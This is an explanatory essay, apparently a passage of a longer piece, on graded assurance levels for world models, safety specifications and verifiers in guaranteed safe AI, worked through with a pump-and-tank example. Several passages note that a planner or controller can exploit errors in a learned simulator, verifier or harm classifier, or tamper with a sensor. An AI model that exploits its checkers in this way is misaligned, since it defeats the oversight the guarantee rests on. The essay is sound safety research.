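# Graded levels of assurance for world models, safety specifications and verifiers

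## The three parts of a safety guarantee and why they are graded

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a figure for how reliably it stays within agreed limits, backed by an argument that outsiders can audit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the idea. The guarantee comes from three components. The world model describes mathematically what may happen in the world when the AI acts. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure for establishing how far the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

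Engineers can build each of the three components well or badly. A world model may be a rough sketch or a careful derivation from physics, and a verifier may run a few hours of trials or produce a proof. Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore gave each component its own scale, with levels W0 to W5 for world models, S0 to S7 for specifications and V0 to V10 for verifiers.

### A pump, a tank and a claim

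An invented example illustrates the roles of the three components. A building stores its water in a 100-litre tank, and an AI runs the pump that fills it. In each control step, the AI pumps in between 0 and 4 litres, and the people in the building draw off between 0 and 5. The tank starts at 50 litres and must not overflow within 1,000 steps.

Suppose the installer says that the controller is safe. Without a description of the world, she can make claims only about the orders the controller sends for given gauge readings. She can show that it never orders more than 4 litres, or that it orders nothing when the gauge reads above 96, but neither fact establishes whether water will overflow. To connect pump orders to floods, somebody has to write down how the water level changes: the new level is the old one, plus what the pump added, minus what people drew. The description can leave out most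 of the world, including the price of electricity, but it must include the height of the rim to predict overflow.

She also has to define "safe". It could mean that the tank never overflows, that it never runs dry, or that the pump doesn't wear out. A controller that never pumps meets the overflow requirement but leaves the building without water, so how useful the guarantee is to residents depends on which requirement she chooses. For a more capable AI, the requirement might be that it never copies itself to outside computers or rewrites its own code, which is harder to define precisely than a water level.

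Once the installer has a written model and requirement, somebody still has to work out whether the controller meets the requirement in that model, and do so in a way that others can inspect.

Systems engineers have older terms for part of this. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). It uses "assurance" for the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which includes specification, validation, design, implementation and verification. The verifier in guaranteed safe AI handles only verification. Whether the overflow rule is the right rule is a question of validation. The glossary has no separate entry for whether the equations describe the actual tank, but Dalrymple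 and his co-authors make that a separate component with its own grade.

### The formal definition

In symbols, the AI system is a policy π, a rule for picking actions based on what it has observed. The world model m takes a situation and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value ψ(π, m) from 0 to 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the guarantee then has a form such as ψ(π, m) ≥ 0.999.

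The tank example shows why m returns a *set* of distributions rather than a single one. If x is the level, a the amount pumped and d the amount drawn, the next level is x + a − d, or zero if that is negative. If the installer knows only that each draw is between 0 and 5 litres, m returns every distribution over the next level that draws in that range could produce. A natural choice for ψ(π, m) is the lowest probability that the level stays at or below 100 litres for 1,000 steps, across all ways of picking distributions from the sets m returns.

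A cautious policy pumps 4 litres when the level is 96 or lower and nothing when it is higher. One step can then raise the level to at most 100, and the level cannot rise when it is above 96. The tank never overflows, whatever people do, so the value is 1.

A simpler policy pumps 2 litres at every step, regardless of the gauge reading. If nobody draws any water, the level reaches 100 litres at step 25 and the tank overflows at step 26. The policy's value is 0 because the model allows this to happen with probability 1, since one of its distributions puts all the weight on a draw of zero.

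The lazy policy does much better under a different model. Suppose m returns a single distribution, in which every draw between 0 and 5 litres is equally likely and independent of earlier draws. The average draw is then 2.5 litres and the pump adds only 2, so the level tends to fall, and a standard random-walk bound puts the chance of overflow within 1,000 steps below one in ten billion. Changing the model of the residents, with the same pump rule and requirement, has raised the value from 0 to almost exactly 1. Which value to believe depends on whether the building ever empties for the holidays, and that can't be settled by working on the controller.

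This is what "relative to the world model" means, and it is easy to lose sight of when someone quotes the number alone.

### Kinds of uncertainty, and two words for trust

Using a set of distributions lets one definition cover several kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as probabilities over possibilities. For example, an engineer who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that two people live in the building and a 30 per cent chance that four do can weight the two patterns of use by those probabilities to get a single distribution.

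Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody assigns a single probability. Modellers usually express it as a set of possibilities. For example, if an engineer knows only that the chance of a step with no draw is between 5 and 40 per cent, the engineer keeps the whole range, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst value in it.

Nondeterminism means listing the behaviours that may occur without giving them probabilities, so a proof must cover every one. "Each draw is between 0 and 5 litres", with no information about how often each amount is drawn, is a nondeterministic model of the residents. Such a model places the strictest requirements on the controller, which the lazy policy failed to meet, but the engineer doesn't have to invent a probability that she has no evidence for.

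Two more terms, "sound" and "conservative", describe how far to trust the result and are easily confused. A bound or proof method is sound if it never overstates safety in the model. If the tank stays below the rim with probability 0.98 in the model, a sound method may give a lower bound of 0.90 but never 0.99. A model is conservative if it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. A model that allows draws from 0 to 5 litres is still conservative for a building where people always draw at least 1 litre.

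A guarantee about the building needs a method that is sound with respect to the model and a model that is conservative with respect to the building. Suppose the tank has an open top and stands outdoors. The model leaves out rain, so it is no longer conservative. The level is 99 litres, the cautious policy has switched the pump off, nobody is drawing water, and 2 litres of rain fall in. The tank overflows, but the proof that it could not is still valid, so an auditor who checked every line would find no error.

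Machine-learning researchers mostly use "world model" in a different sense, to mean a model that the AI has learned and uses to predict the consequences of its own actions. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works on the safety of such models and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not make them safe, since errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution or later updates. The pump controller might contain a world model in this sense, such as a neural network that forecasts the evening's demand, but the verifier does not have to use it. If the verifier's own model permits any draw from 0 to 5 litres, the guarantee for the cautious policy holds however bad the forecasts are, because that policy uses only the level.

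An engineer could also verify the controller against the learned forecaster, but Yu's caution would then apply. The forecaster will score well on accuracy if it is right about the average evening, even if it is wrong about the one week a year when the building is empty and the tank overflows.

### The scales and their ordering rule

The scales come from the 2024 paper, which was posted on 10 May and revised a week later and again in July. Broadly, the world-model scale runs from having no model to having one proved faithful to physics, the specification scale from human judgement to a complete formal statement, and the verifier scale from ad hoc trials to proofs. A profile combines one grade from each scale, such as W3, S3, V9. With six, eight and eleven levels, there are 528 possible profiles. The paper orders the levels within each scale separately.

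The authors state their ordering rule openly. They rank the levels by how much safety an approach would give "if successfully implemented".

The rule ranks an approach by what it would deliver once finished and ignores how likely anyone is to finish it. Suppose one team proposes to model the building by listing the possible draws from the tank, which a plumber could check in an afternoon. Another proposes to derive the residents' behaviour from the physics of their bodies. Under the rule, the physics project correctly ranks higher, even though it has no realistic prospect of being ready within the tank's lifetime. The ranking leaves out cost and time for the same reason, so the levels are not a list of which approaches to pursue first.

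A less obvious difficulty with "successfully" is that success at the higher levels is often hard to observe. The installer who forgot about the rain believed she had a conservative model, and she could not have learned otherwise from her paperwork before the first storm. Under the rule, the grade applies to the model she meant to build. The model she actually built may be worth much less, perhaps less than a season of testing on the roof, and a reader can't tell from the grade alone which of the two she has.

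The rule is still reasonable, provided that people don't use it to forecast success. It orders the levels by what a finished component would offer, and that order can stay the same as tools improve. A scale that tracked the chances of success would need constant revision, because those chances change from year to year.

### Grades of assurance and grades of danger

Readers who follow AI policy will know another set of numbered levels, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) of the AI company Anthropic, which rise with the danger of the model and the protection it calls for. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), an ASL Standard is a set of technical and operational measures. Anthropic (2026) explains in its published history of the policy that a model which reaches certain capability thresholds requires an upgrade to ASL-3 safeguards. A higher V level instead means a better way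 of checking a claim, whatever the system is.

How dangerous a system is does not determine how well the claims about its safety are supported. The pump controller cannot help anyone make a weapon, so it belongs at the bottom of any scale of danger, yet a short proof shows that it will not flood the building. A frontier language model may belong near the top of that scale while the claims about it rest on little except test results.

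Anthropic has since shifted partly from levels of danger to questions of assurance. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the industry-wide recommendations are based on strong arguments for safety "rather than AI Safety Levels", although the company keeps its ASL-3 protections. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should give a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

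The policy has no scale for how strong an argument is, and Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. When the company judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The W, S and V levels are an attempt to grade the strength of such arguments, one component at a time, for systems whose surroundings are far harder to describe than a tank with one pump and a few taps.

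## World models: from no model to models proved faithful to physics

The installer's model of the tank is one line of arithmetic and a limit on how much water people can draw. The model's grade depends on where it came from and how it was checked. Dalrymple and colleagues define six levels.

| Level | What the engineers have | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| W0 | No world model, only assumptions buried in the training data and the AI's design | Nothing about the world |
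| W1 | A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can read | The definition names no check |
| W2 | A learned generator of causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to specific models made by people |
| W3 | One causal model or a distribution over several, perhaps made with machine learning | Every part, through an audit by human experts |
| W4 | A model of some real phenomenon | A formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws |
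| W5 | No world model | That the specification holds in every possible world |

### W0: assumptions that nobody writes down

An installer at W0 runs the pump for a season, sees no flood and assumes the next season will go the same way. She has not written this assumption down, so a colleague who knows that the building will be empty in August has nothing to correct.

The step up from W0 can be small. In a forum discussion of the paper, Skalse remarked that one could perhaps treat even the i.i.d. assumption as a world model, though he had something far more detailed in mind. This assumption is that inputs come independently from one unchanging distribution. For the tank, it would mean that residents will use water next year as they did last year. That is a poor model, but now that it is stated, the colleague can point out that it is false for August.

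### W1: a simulator that nobody can read

At W1, engineers train a simulator on the tank's records to predict the next water level from the current level and the pump command. The simulator may fit the records very well and still be wrong about what the pump does.

Suppose the old controller pumped only in the evenings, when everyone was at home. In each step it added 4 litres and people drew 5, so the level fell by 1. A simulator trained on levels and pump orders, but not on how much water people drew, learns that pumping 4 litres lowers the level by 1. If a new controller turns the pump on at three in the morning, with the level at 98 litres, the simulator predicts 97. But nobody is drawing water, so the pump brings the total to 102 and the tank overflows.

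*Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 review by Wang, Yu and colleagues that covers learned models of this sort, notes that such errors can build up over a long simulation. Planners can also favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A test on ordinary evenings is therefore a poor guide to the error a planner will encounter, because the planner searches for actions with unusually good predicted results.

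The simulator's omissions depend on what its makers trained it to predict. Wang and colleagues distinguish having enough information for the task from having enough for safety. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns only what it needs for planning and does not reconstruct its observations. A tank simulator trained in a similar way to predict the electricity bill could treat 95 litres and 99 litres as the same state, because the bill is the same. Models that generate video pose a different problem, because realistic pictures can hide wrong physics. A learned simulator gives stronger evidence about a controller when the two are independent. If both are trained on the same two years of records, and those records don't include a week when the building was empty, neither will have learned from such a week.

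A black-box world model can still provide more assurance than trials alone. In an example from Skalse, developers want to show that a chess-playing AI cannot lose within some number of moves. Human opponents could look for ways to beat it, but they might miss one. The developers could instead train a second network on the rules of chess, which are much easier to learn than good play, estimate how often it gets the rules wrong, and prove the claim relative to the learned rules. During a game, they could also compare the second network's predictions with what happens and shut the chess AI down at the first mismatch. Skalse adds that the chess AI might exploit the second network's remaining errors, and that he is considering situations within the range of the training data.

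The tank example shows why that last condition matters. If an engineer tests the simulator on 10,000 steps chosen at random from the records and finds no error, she can be 95 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than 0.03 per cent of such steps. But a controller that often pumps at night may spend most of its time in steps that are rare in the records, where the simulator could err more often. Monitoring helps only if a mismatch appears early enough to act on, and when the tank holds 98 litres, it would detect no mismatch before the flood itself.

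### W2: a generator of causal models

A causal model lists variables, such as the pump's output, the draw and the level, and gives an equation for each variable in terms of whatever affects it. It can therefore predict the effects of interventions. When somebody sets the pump by hand, the pump's equation no longer applies, but the others still do. Setting the pump by hand does not open any taps, so a causal model that includes taps predicts the three-in-the-morning case correctly.

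At W2, engineers train a generator that produces many causal models, each with a probability. They test it by checking how much probability it assigns to models that people have made. For the tank, it should strongly favour the plumber's rule (old level plus inflow minus draw) over a rule in which pumping lowers the level. The definition doesn't say how much probability is enough. The test also covers only what the human models cover, so a generator can assign the plumber's rule a high probability while giving no weight to rain.

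Dalrymple and colleagues describe Bayesian learning as one way to build such a generator. The learner starts with a prior probability for each theory of the world and adjusts it according to how well the theory predicted the data, which gives the posterior. The posterior usually can't be computed exactly, so they suggest approximations, such as neural networks trained to sample theories from it. With more training, the distribution of the samples should get closer to the posterior.

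### Caution towards plausible theories

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has taken this approach furthest. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory is true. They picture a committee in which one unidentified member holds the correct theory. A majority vote could be wrong, because the correct member may be in the minority. The highest risk that any member predicts is a safe upper limit, but using it would let one member with an implausible theory block any action. The committee should therefore count only members whose theories remain plausible.

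In symbols, the posterior of a theory τ given data D is proportional to its prior P(τ) times the probability that τ gave to the data. Let τ* be the true theory, H the event of harm and x the action under consideration. When the observations are i.i.d., the posterior eventually concentrates on τ*. From some point on,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ′, D),

where τ′ is the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. The proof does not give the number of observations this takes, so an engineer cannot tell whether she has reached it.

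The second bound drops the i.i.d. assumption, which a controller that keeps changing its behaviour would violate. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, the true risk is at most the highest risk that any kept theory predicts.

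Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This lower bound is greater than α, and the combined posterior can't exceed 1, so the true theory stays on the list as long as the bound holds.

We can apply this to the lazy policy, which pumps 2 litres at every step. After a year of records, three theories of the building remain. In the first, with posterior 0.90, somebody is always at home and a flood is almost impossible. In the second, with posterior 0.09, the building is sometimes empty and the chance of a flood is 0.6. In the third, with posterior 0.01, people leave for months, rain gets in and the chance of a flood is 0.9. Averaging over the theories, weighted by their posteriors, gives a flood risk of about 6 per cent.

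For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, and if every theory started with a prior of at least 0.1, α must be below 0.005. At α = 0.004, all three theories stay on the list and the bound is 0.9. Raising α to 0.05 would remove the rain theory and lower the bound to 0.6, but confidence in it might then be below 50 per cent. A simpler version skips the sorting and divides the largest product of posterior and harm by δ × P(τ*). Here it gives 10.8, which is useless as a limit on a probability, and the paper warns that this can happen.

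These bounds rest on the strong assumptions that the true theory is on a finite or infinite list of theories and has a prior above zero. An engineer can choose α from the smallest prior if the list is finite, but on an infinite list the priors shrink towards zero, so no choice of α covers every theory. If the true theory is not on the list, then in the i.i.d. case the posterior settles on the theories statistically closest to it, which may predict the daily water level well and still be wrong about floods.

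In the paper's experiment, all the assumptions behind the second bound hold. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions, whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory, and the agent initially treats them all as equally likely. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail based on the second bound with α near 0 rejected almost every action, which prevented deaths but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories.

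The experiment also showed that scoring such a guardrail by its overall record can be misleading. With a large α, the estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theoretical guarantee required, but this good record came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of one half, the estimate was usually too low.

Data cannot always distinguish between theories that disagree about harm. In one theory, H means that the tank overflowed, and in another it means that the overflow sensor recorded an overflow. Both predict the same observations while the sensor works, so those observations cannot favour either theory. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both remain among the theories the system considers. If the true theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, a cautious system can avoid tampering even before it has seen any.

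The work has since moved from explicit theories towards a single network that approximates the posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "the caretaker claimed that the roof is sound" from "the roof is sound", so that the network learns to estimate whether claims are true instead of repeating them. A guardrail then uses the network to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm.

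Training could, however, produce a predictor that tends to understate harm. The 2026 paper bounds the probability of this by C × R. Among possible predictors with about the same training loss, R is the largest share that would be dangerous before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. The paper does not measure either quantity. It argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

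Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the data contain enough to recognise a hazard. Even a perfectly honest network may report that the lazy policy is safe if its training records contain no empty weeks. They also give only a list of requirements, not an algorithm, for the step that sorts claims from facts.

### W3: causal models that experts have audited

At W3, people who know the domain read the whole model. For the tank, this takes an hour. A plumber reads the equation, asks whether the tank has a roof, learns that it doesn't, and adds a term for rain. Her audit can catch an omission that fitting the model to dry-season records would never reveal.

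Engineers and scientists have written models by hand for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics. For larger systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having a language model write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random choices. People can often read such code because the language model learned from programs that people wrote. The result could reach W2, W3 or possibly W4, depending on how thoroughly somebody audits it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

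An audit can fail even when every auditor is competent. The auditors may share a blind spot, as engineers in a dry country might all overlook rain. Or each of a model's ten thousand equations may look reasonable on its own, while together they produce behavior nobody foresaw. The W3 definition requires a full audit but doesn't define one, so two W3 models can have received very different amounts of scrutiny.

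People are the hardest thing to represent in an interpretable model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic model that allows each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance.

In the tank model, the upper limit of 5 litres on each draw can come from the width of the pipes, without a model of the residents' psychology. Somebody still has to choose which resident behaviours the model allows. The model is no longer conservative if it leaves out a resident emptying a bucket into the tank, but no controller can pass if it includes a resident leaving a hose running into the tank.

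### W4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physics

A model leaves out most of what it describes, and a sound abstraction is one that does so safely. Call the detailed model f, the simplified model g, and the rule that translates detailed states into simplified ones a. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness by the condition

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "and then". On the left, an engineer runs the detailed model for one step and then translates the result. On the right, she translates first and then runs the simplified model. The symbol ⪯ requires the right-hand route to allow everything that the left-hand route can produce, though it may allow more. The original condition covers models with probabilities. For the tank, where draws have only a range, it means that one set of outcomes contains the other.

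For example, the detailed model could be the tank equation, with 0 to 4 litres pumped in and 0 to 5 drawn off, and the simplified model could record only which 10-litre band the level is in. With the pump on and the level between 80 and 90, the next level is at least 80 + 0 − 5 = 75 and at most 90 + 4 − 0 = 94. These outcomes fall in the bands 70–80, 80–90 and 90–100, so the simplified model must allow all three.

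If an engineer leaves out the top band because the level seldom gets there in one step, the model becomes unsound. A tank that starts below 90 litres could never rise above 90 in the model, so she could "prove" that 10 litres of space always remain.

A model that allows too much may be too imprecise to prove that a safe controller is safe. Suppose a controller pumps in up to 4 litres when the level is below 90 and nothing otherwise. The level can reach 94 at most from below 90, and it can't rise from 90 or above, so the tank never overflows. The banded model is precise enough to prove this. But if the engineer is unsure of the pump's rating and assumes an inflow of up to 12 litres, the model allows the level to rise from just below 90 to almost 102. The proof then fails, even though the model is still sound and the controller is as safe as before.

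The width of the bands matters in the same way. The cautious policy from earlier, which pumps until the level passes 96, is safe. But the banded model puts 91 and 99 litres in the same band, so it has to allow for 4 litres being added to 99.

All this shows only that the bands are faithful to the equation, but W4 requires the detailed model to be fundamental physical law. The tank equation is an engineer's assumption, and the proof about the bands stays valid even when rain falls through the open top and the equation no longer describes the tank. To reach W4, she would have to derive the equation from the physics of water, pipes and pumps, and prove that it allows everything the physics allows.

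Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious. They argue that current theories of physics, though unfinished, are accurate in the domains that matter; quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also require that nothing pushes the system outside those domains. They expect the computation to be immense, and suggest building the model in layers, as science describes fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

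Even a perfect model of physics would be incomplete, because physical laws describe how a state changes but don't specify the state itself. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so modellers have to infer them from observation and account for uncertainty. Similarly, conservation of mass gives the tank's new level as the old level plus inflow minus draw, but someone has to measure the height of the rim.

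### W5: specifications that hold in every possible world

At W5, the engineer uses no world model and instead proves that the specification holds whatever the world is like.

Very few useful specifications hold in every possible world. "The controller never orders more than 4 litres" can, because it concerns only the controller, but "The tank never overflows" fails in a world with heavy rain. Some proofs about software hold whatever the AI does, but they still make assumptions about the software's surroundings.

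A world model that always returned every possible distribution over what happens next would rule nothing out, so proving a specification in it would amount to proving it in all possible worlds. W5 is therefore the most conservative model possible, and it assumes even less than W4.

### Does the order hold?

For a fixed specification, W5 ranks highest under the paper's rule because a proof for all worlds covers the real one without any assumptions. W0 ranks lowest because it proves nothing about any world. It is odd but consistent that both levels lack a model. Comparing different systems is harder, because an engineer who reaches W5 has usually given up the specification she wanted. For example, a W3 claim that the tank won't flood is more useful to the residents than a W5 claim about pump orders.

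The paper's own examples fit the definitions less well. It says that writing a world model by hand would produce a model at W4 or W5, and it includes aircraft controllers among its examples. But by the definitions, W5 has no world model, and W4 requires a formal derivation from fundamental physics, which hand-written engineering models do not normally have. W3 seems the right grade for them. The paper also mentions modelling sensors at W5, which makes sense only if W5 means the most rigorous kind of model. Anyone who grades a hand-written model should therefore say whether the grade follows the definitions or the examples, since the two can differ by two levels.

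A W4 model is also not always better than a W3 model. A W4 proof covers the laws, but the starting conditions may come from a hasty measurement, whereas a W3 audit covers both, though less rigorously. If a tank's rim is actually at 95 litres, a W4 model that puts it elsewhere is worse than a W3 model whose auditor checked the rim.

The order from W1 to W3 is easier to defend, because each level gives outsiders more to inspect. A W2 system could still be safer than a W3 system in some cases, since W3 allows a single audited model while W2 spreads probability over many. This would happen if the experts all forgot about rain but the generator gave it a probability of 2 per cent. The ranking rule excludes such cases, because an audit that missed the rain did not succeed.

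### Can a readable model predict well enough?

W3 requires a model that experts can read and that predicts whatever the specification mentions. In the forum discussion, one commenter doubted that anybody could achieve both for an advanced AI, even with vast amounts of AI labour, and thought conservatism would not help much. If an AI writes software, for example, the world model must distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security hole. Otherwise, the verifier would have to block all the code. But a model that could make this distinction would probably need nearly as much intelligence as the AI.

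Skalse replied that the model has to be good only at predicting the variables in the specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce, so it need not predict as well as the AI does. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting its users. He thinks rules such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might not need a very detailed model either.

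The commenter objected that safety variables can depend on almost anything else in the world, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. Bridges and protocols also do little to support the argument, because conventional tools already handle them. The argument depends on whether there are properties that today's tools can't check but a narrow, readable model could. Skalse proposed a detailed computational model of the human body, which might show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model, though he thinks AI tools could plausibly create one before very long. His case is reasonable, but the paper itself gives toxicity as an example of something physics alone can't determine, so the model would need a great many measurements of real bodies.

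They also disagreed about where the difficulty lies. The commenter thought nearly all the interesting work was in finding out whether a learned model internally represents that harm will follow, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Skalse agreed for a network trained on raw sensor data and interpreted afterwards, but he was not optimistic about that approach. He pointed out that developers could instead train a network to directly predict the variables in the definition of harm, or write the model with the help of language models. Direct training works for the tank because a gauge reports the level, but it is much harder for a variable such as "this advice harmed someone", which no instrument measures.

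Skalse and the commenter disagreed less about Bayesian methods. Skalse thinks these methods should handle unfamiliar situations better, because ordinary networks often make confident predictions from a misleading pattern. He conceded that a Bayesian learner with the same prior as an ordinary neural network should behave much like a large collection of such networks, and that the practical gains are speculative until there is a concrete algorithm. The commenter also asked how a system that is cautious across a million models would ever do anything, and the guardrail that rejected almost every action suggests that the worry is fair. Skalse answered that partial hypotheses are often enough. For example, almost everyone would bet that a random building has a door, even though nobody could guess its floor plan. Likewise, the pump controller doesn't need to know when people will take baths. It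 only needs some confidence that nobody will pour water in.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a verifier can allow for errors in the model, for instance by discounting the guarantee at each step where the model might be wrong. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that the world is predictable enough for accurate models to exist. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

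Their point about dangerous plans doesn't fully answer the commenter's doubt, which was about readable models. If an AI can predict the world well enough to be dangerous, then accurate models exist, but the AI's own model may be one that nobody can read. Skalse seems right about bridges, tanks and rules that concern a few well-defined variables. For an AI that writes arbitrary software or advises people on their lives, nobody in the exchange described a readable model that would be good enough. In another comment, Skalse said that developers would probably have to accept some uninterpretable components to stay competitive, at least in some domains. A world model with such components would be part W3 and part W1.

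## Safety specifications: from human judgement to complete formal statements

Even with a perfect model of the building, we would need a specification to define which results are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from S0 to S7.

| Level | The specification | A version for the tank | Who or what interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | The controller just tries to keep the electricity bill low | Nobody |
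| S1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges | Residents read the pump's log each week and vote on whether it looks safe | The judges |
| S2 | A statement in natural language | "Don't let the water harm anyone", which a language model applies to each pump order | A black-box AI |
| S3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The level never exceeds 100 litres | The rules of the logic |
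| S4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | The building never enters a state that a network classes as "someone harmed" | The logic, with a network for the hard word |
| S5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | Forty rules on level, pressure, temperature and noise, all checked by a plumber | The logic, once the auditors agree with each part |
| S6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | A definition of harm that covers everyone the water can reach | The logic, using values that the authors chose |
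| S7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Whatever the residents could want from the tank in any circumstances | The logic |

### S0 to S2: judgement in place of rules

At S0, the verifier has nothing to check. The controller may have a goal, such as a low electricity bill, but a flood would not count as a failure.

The judges at S1 can object to things that nobody thought to write down, such as an odd smell in the water. But they can judge only what they observe, and a slow leak inside a wall doesn't appear in the pump's log. They also see only a sample of what the controller might do, so their approval of last week's log is little evidence that it will behave acceptably in August, when the building is empty.

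Developers can train a reward function on such votes, which gives the verifier a number to use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most sources of data, even in unlimited quantities, do not single out one reward function. Suppose the residents approve of every night on which the pump stays off and the tank ends at 60 litres. Their votes fit a wish for quiet and a wish for 60 litres equally well. If somebody leaves a tap running one night, the pump must stay off to keep the night quiet but run to keep the tank at 60 litres.

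An S2 specification is easy to write, and a language model can apply it to cases that its author never imagined. But nobody can inspect how the model interprets the sentence. The model might or might not count a cold shower as harm, and its answer could change with the next version. A controller that plans by searching for orders the model approves will also tend to find ones that it wrongly accepts, just as a planner exploits errors in a learned simulator.

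### S3: a rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time. The installer's overflow rule looks like this:

□[0,1000] (x ≤ 100)

The box means "always", the numbers beside it give the range of steps, and x is the water level. Signal temporal logic, which *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) uses for this kind of rule, treats a condition as true when some function of the state is zero or more. Here the function is 100 − x. A run's score is the smallest value the function takes, which shows the margin by which the run kept or broke the rule. A run that peaks at 97 litres scores 3, and one that peaks at 102 scores −2.

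If the installer is content with a high probability, she can write

P≥0.999 ( □[0,1000] (x ≤ 100) ),

which requires at least 99.9 per cent of runs to stay below the rim throughout. The position of the P matters. *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives an example with the probability inside the box: at every step, x should be positive with at least 95 per cent probability. If the installer moved her 99.9 per cent inside the box and the steps were independent, the chance of getting through all 1,000 without a flood could be as low as 37 per cent.

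A diamond means "eventually". With an arrow for "if ... then", the installer can ask for a tank that refills promptly:

□ (x < 20 → ◇[0,30] (x ≥ 40)).

A specification might require that whenever the water level drops below 20 litres, it reaches 40 within 30 steps. No controller can guarantee this seemingly reasonable requirement in the nondeterministic model, where the residents may draw 5 litres at every step while the pump adds at most 4. The specification could instead require the pump to add 4 litres whenever the level is below 20, written □ (x < 20 → a = 4), where x is the level and a is the amount pumped. Any controller can obey that rule, but it no longer guarantees the residents any particular amount of water.

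Formal specifications can also express requirements that reward functions typically cannot. For example, the installer may not want a burglar to learn from the pump's noise whether the family on the third floor is away. No single run can show whether the controller meets this requirement, because the requirement compares what the pump does when the family is away with what it does when they are at home. Computer scientists call a requirement on several runs taken together a hyperproperty.

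The logic leaves no room for interpretation, so an S3 specification can fail only because its author wrote something wrong or left something out. The author may get the height of the rim wrong, or cover only the water level, which would allow the controller to let the water stagnate. Narrow rules can still be valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that provably reject logins without the right credentials.

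### S4: rules that depend on a neural network

Suppose the installer wants a broader rule, "no one is harmed by the water". There is no gauge for harm, so she writes most of the rule in logic and trains a neural network to supply the missing term:

P≥0.999 ( □[0,1000] ¬harmed(s) ).

The symbol ¬ means "not", and s is the state of the building, including what its cameras see. The term harmed(s) is true whenever the network classifies somebody as harmed.

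A proof of this formula is a proof about the network's output. To turn it into a claim about people, the installer has to allow for the network's errors. Let H be the event that the water really harms somebody during the run, and C the event that the network reports harm at least once. The verifier shows that the probability of C is at most q. The miss rate m is the chance that the network reports nothing when somebody does come to harm. Then

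(1 − m) × P(H) = P(H and C) ≤ P(C) ≤ q,

and so P(H) ≤ q / (1 − m).

With q at 0.001 and a miss rate of 2 per cent, the bound on real harm is 0.00102, only slightly above q. But the miss rate depends on which kinds of harm the controller causes. Suppose the network learned from footage of people slipping on wet floors or scalding themselves. A controller that avoids floods by keeping the water nearly still may let bacteria grow, and residents then fall ill in their flats, where the cameras can't see them. If the network misses 90 per cent of the harm under this controller, the bound rises to 0.01. If it misses 99.9 per cent, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

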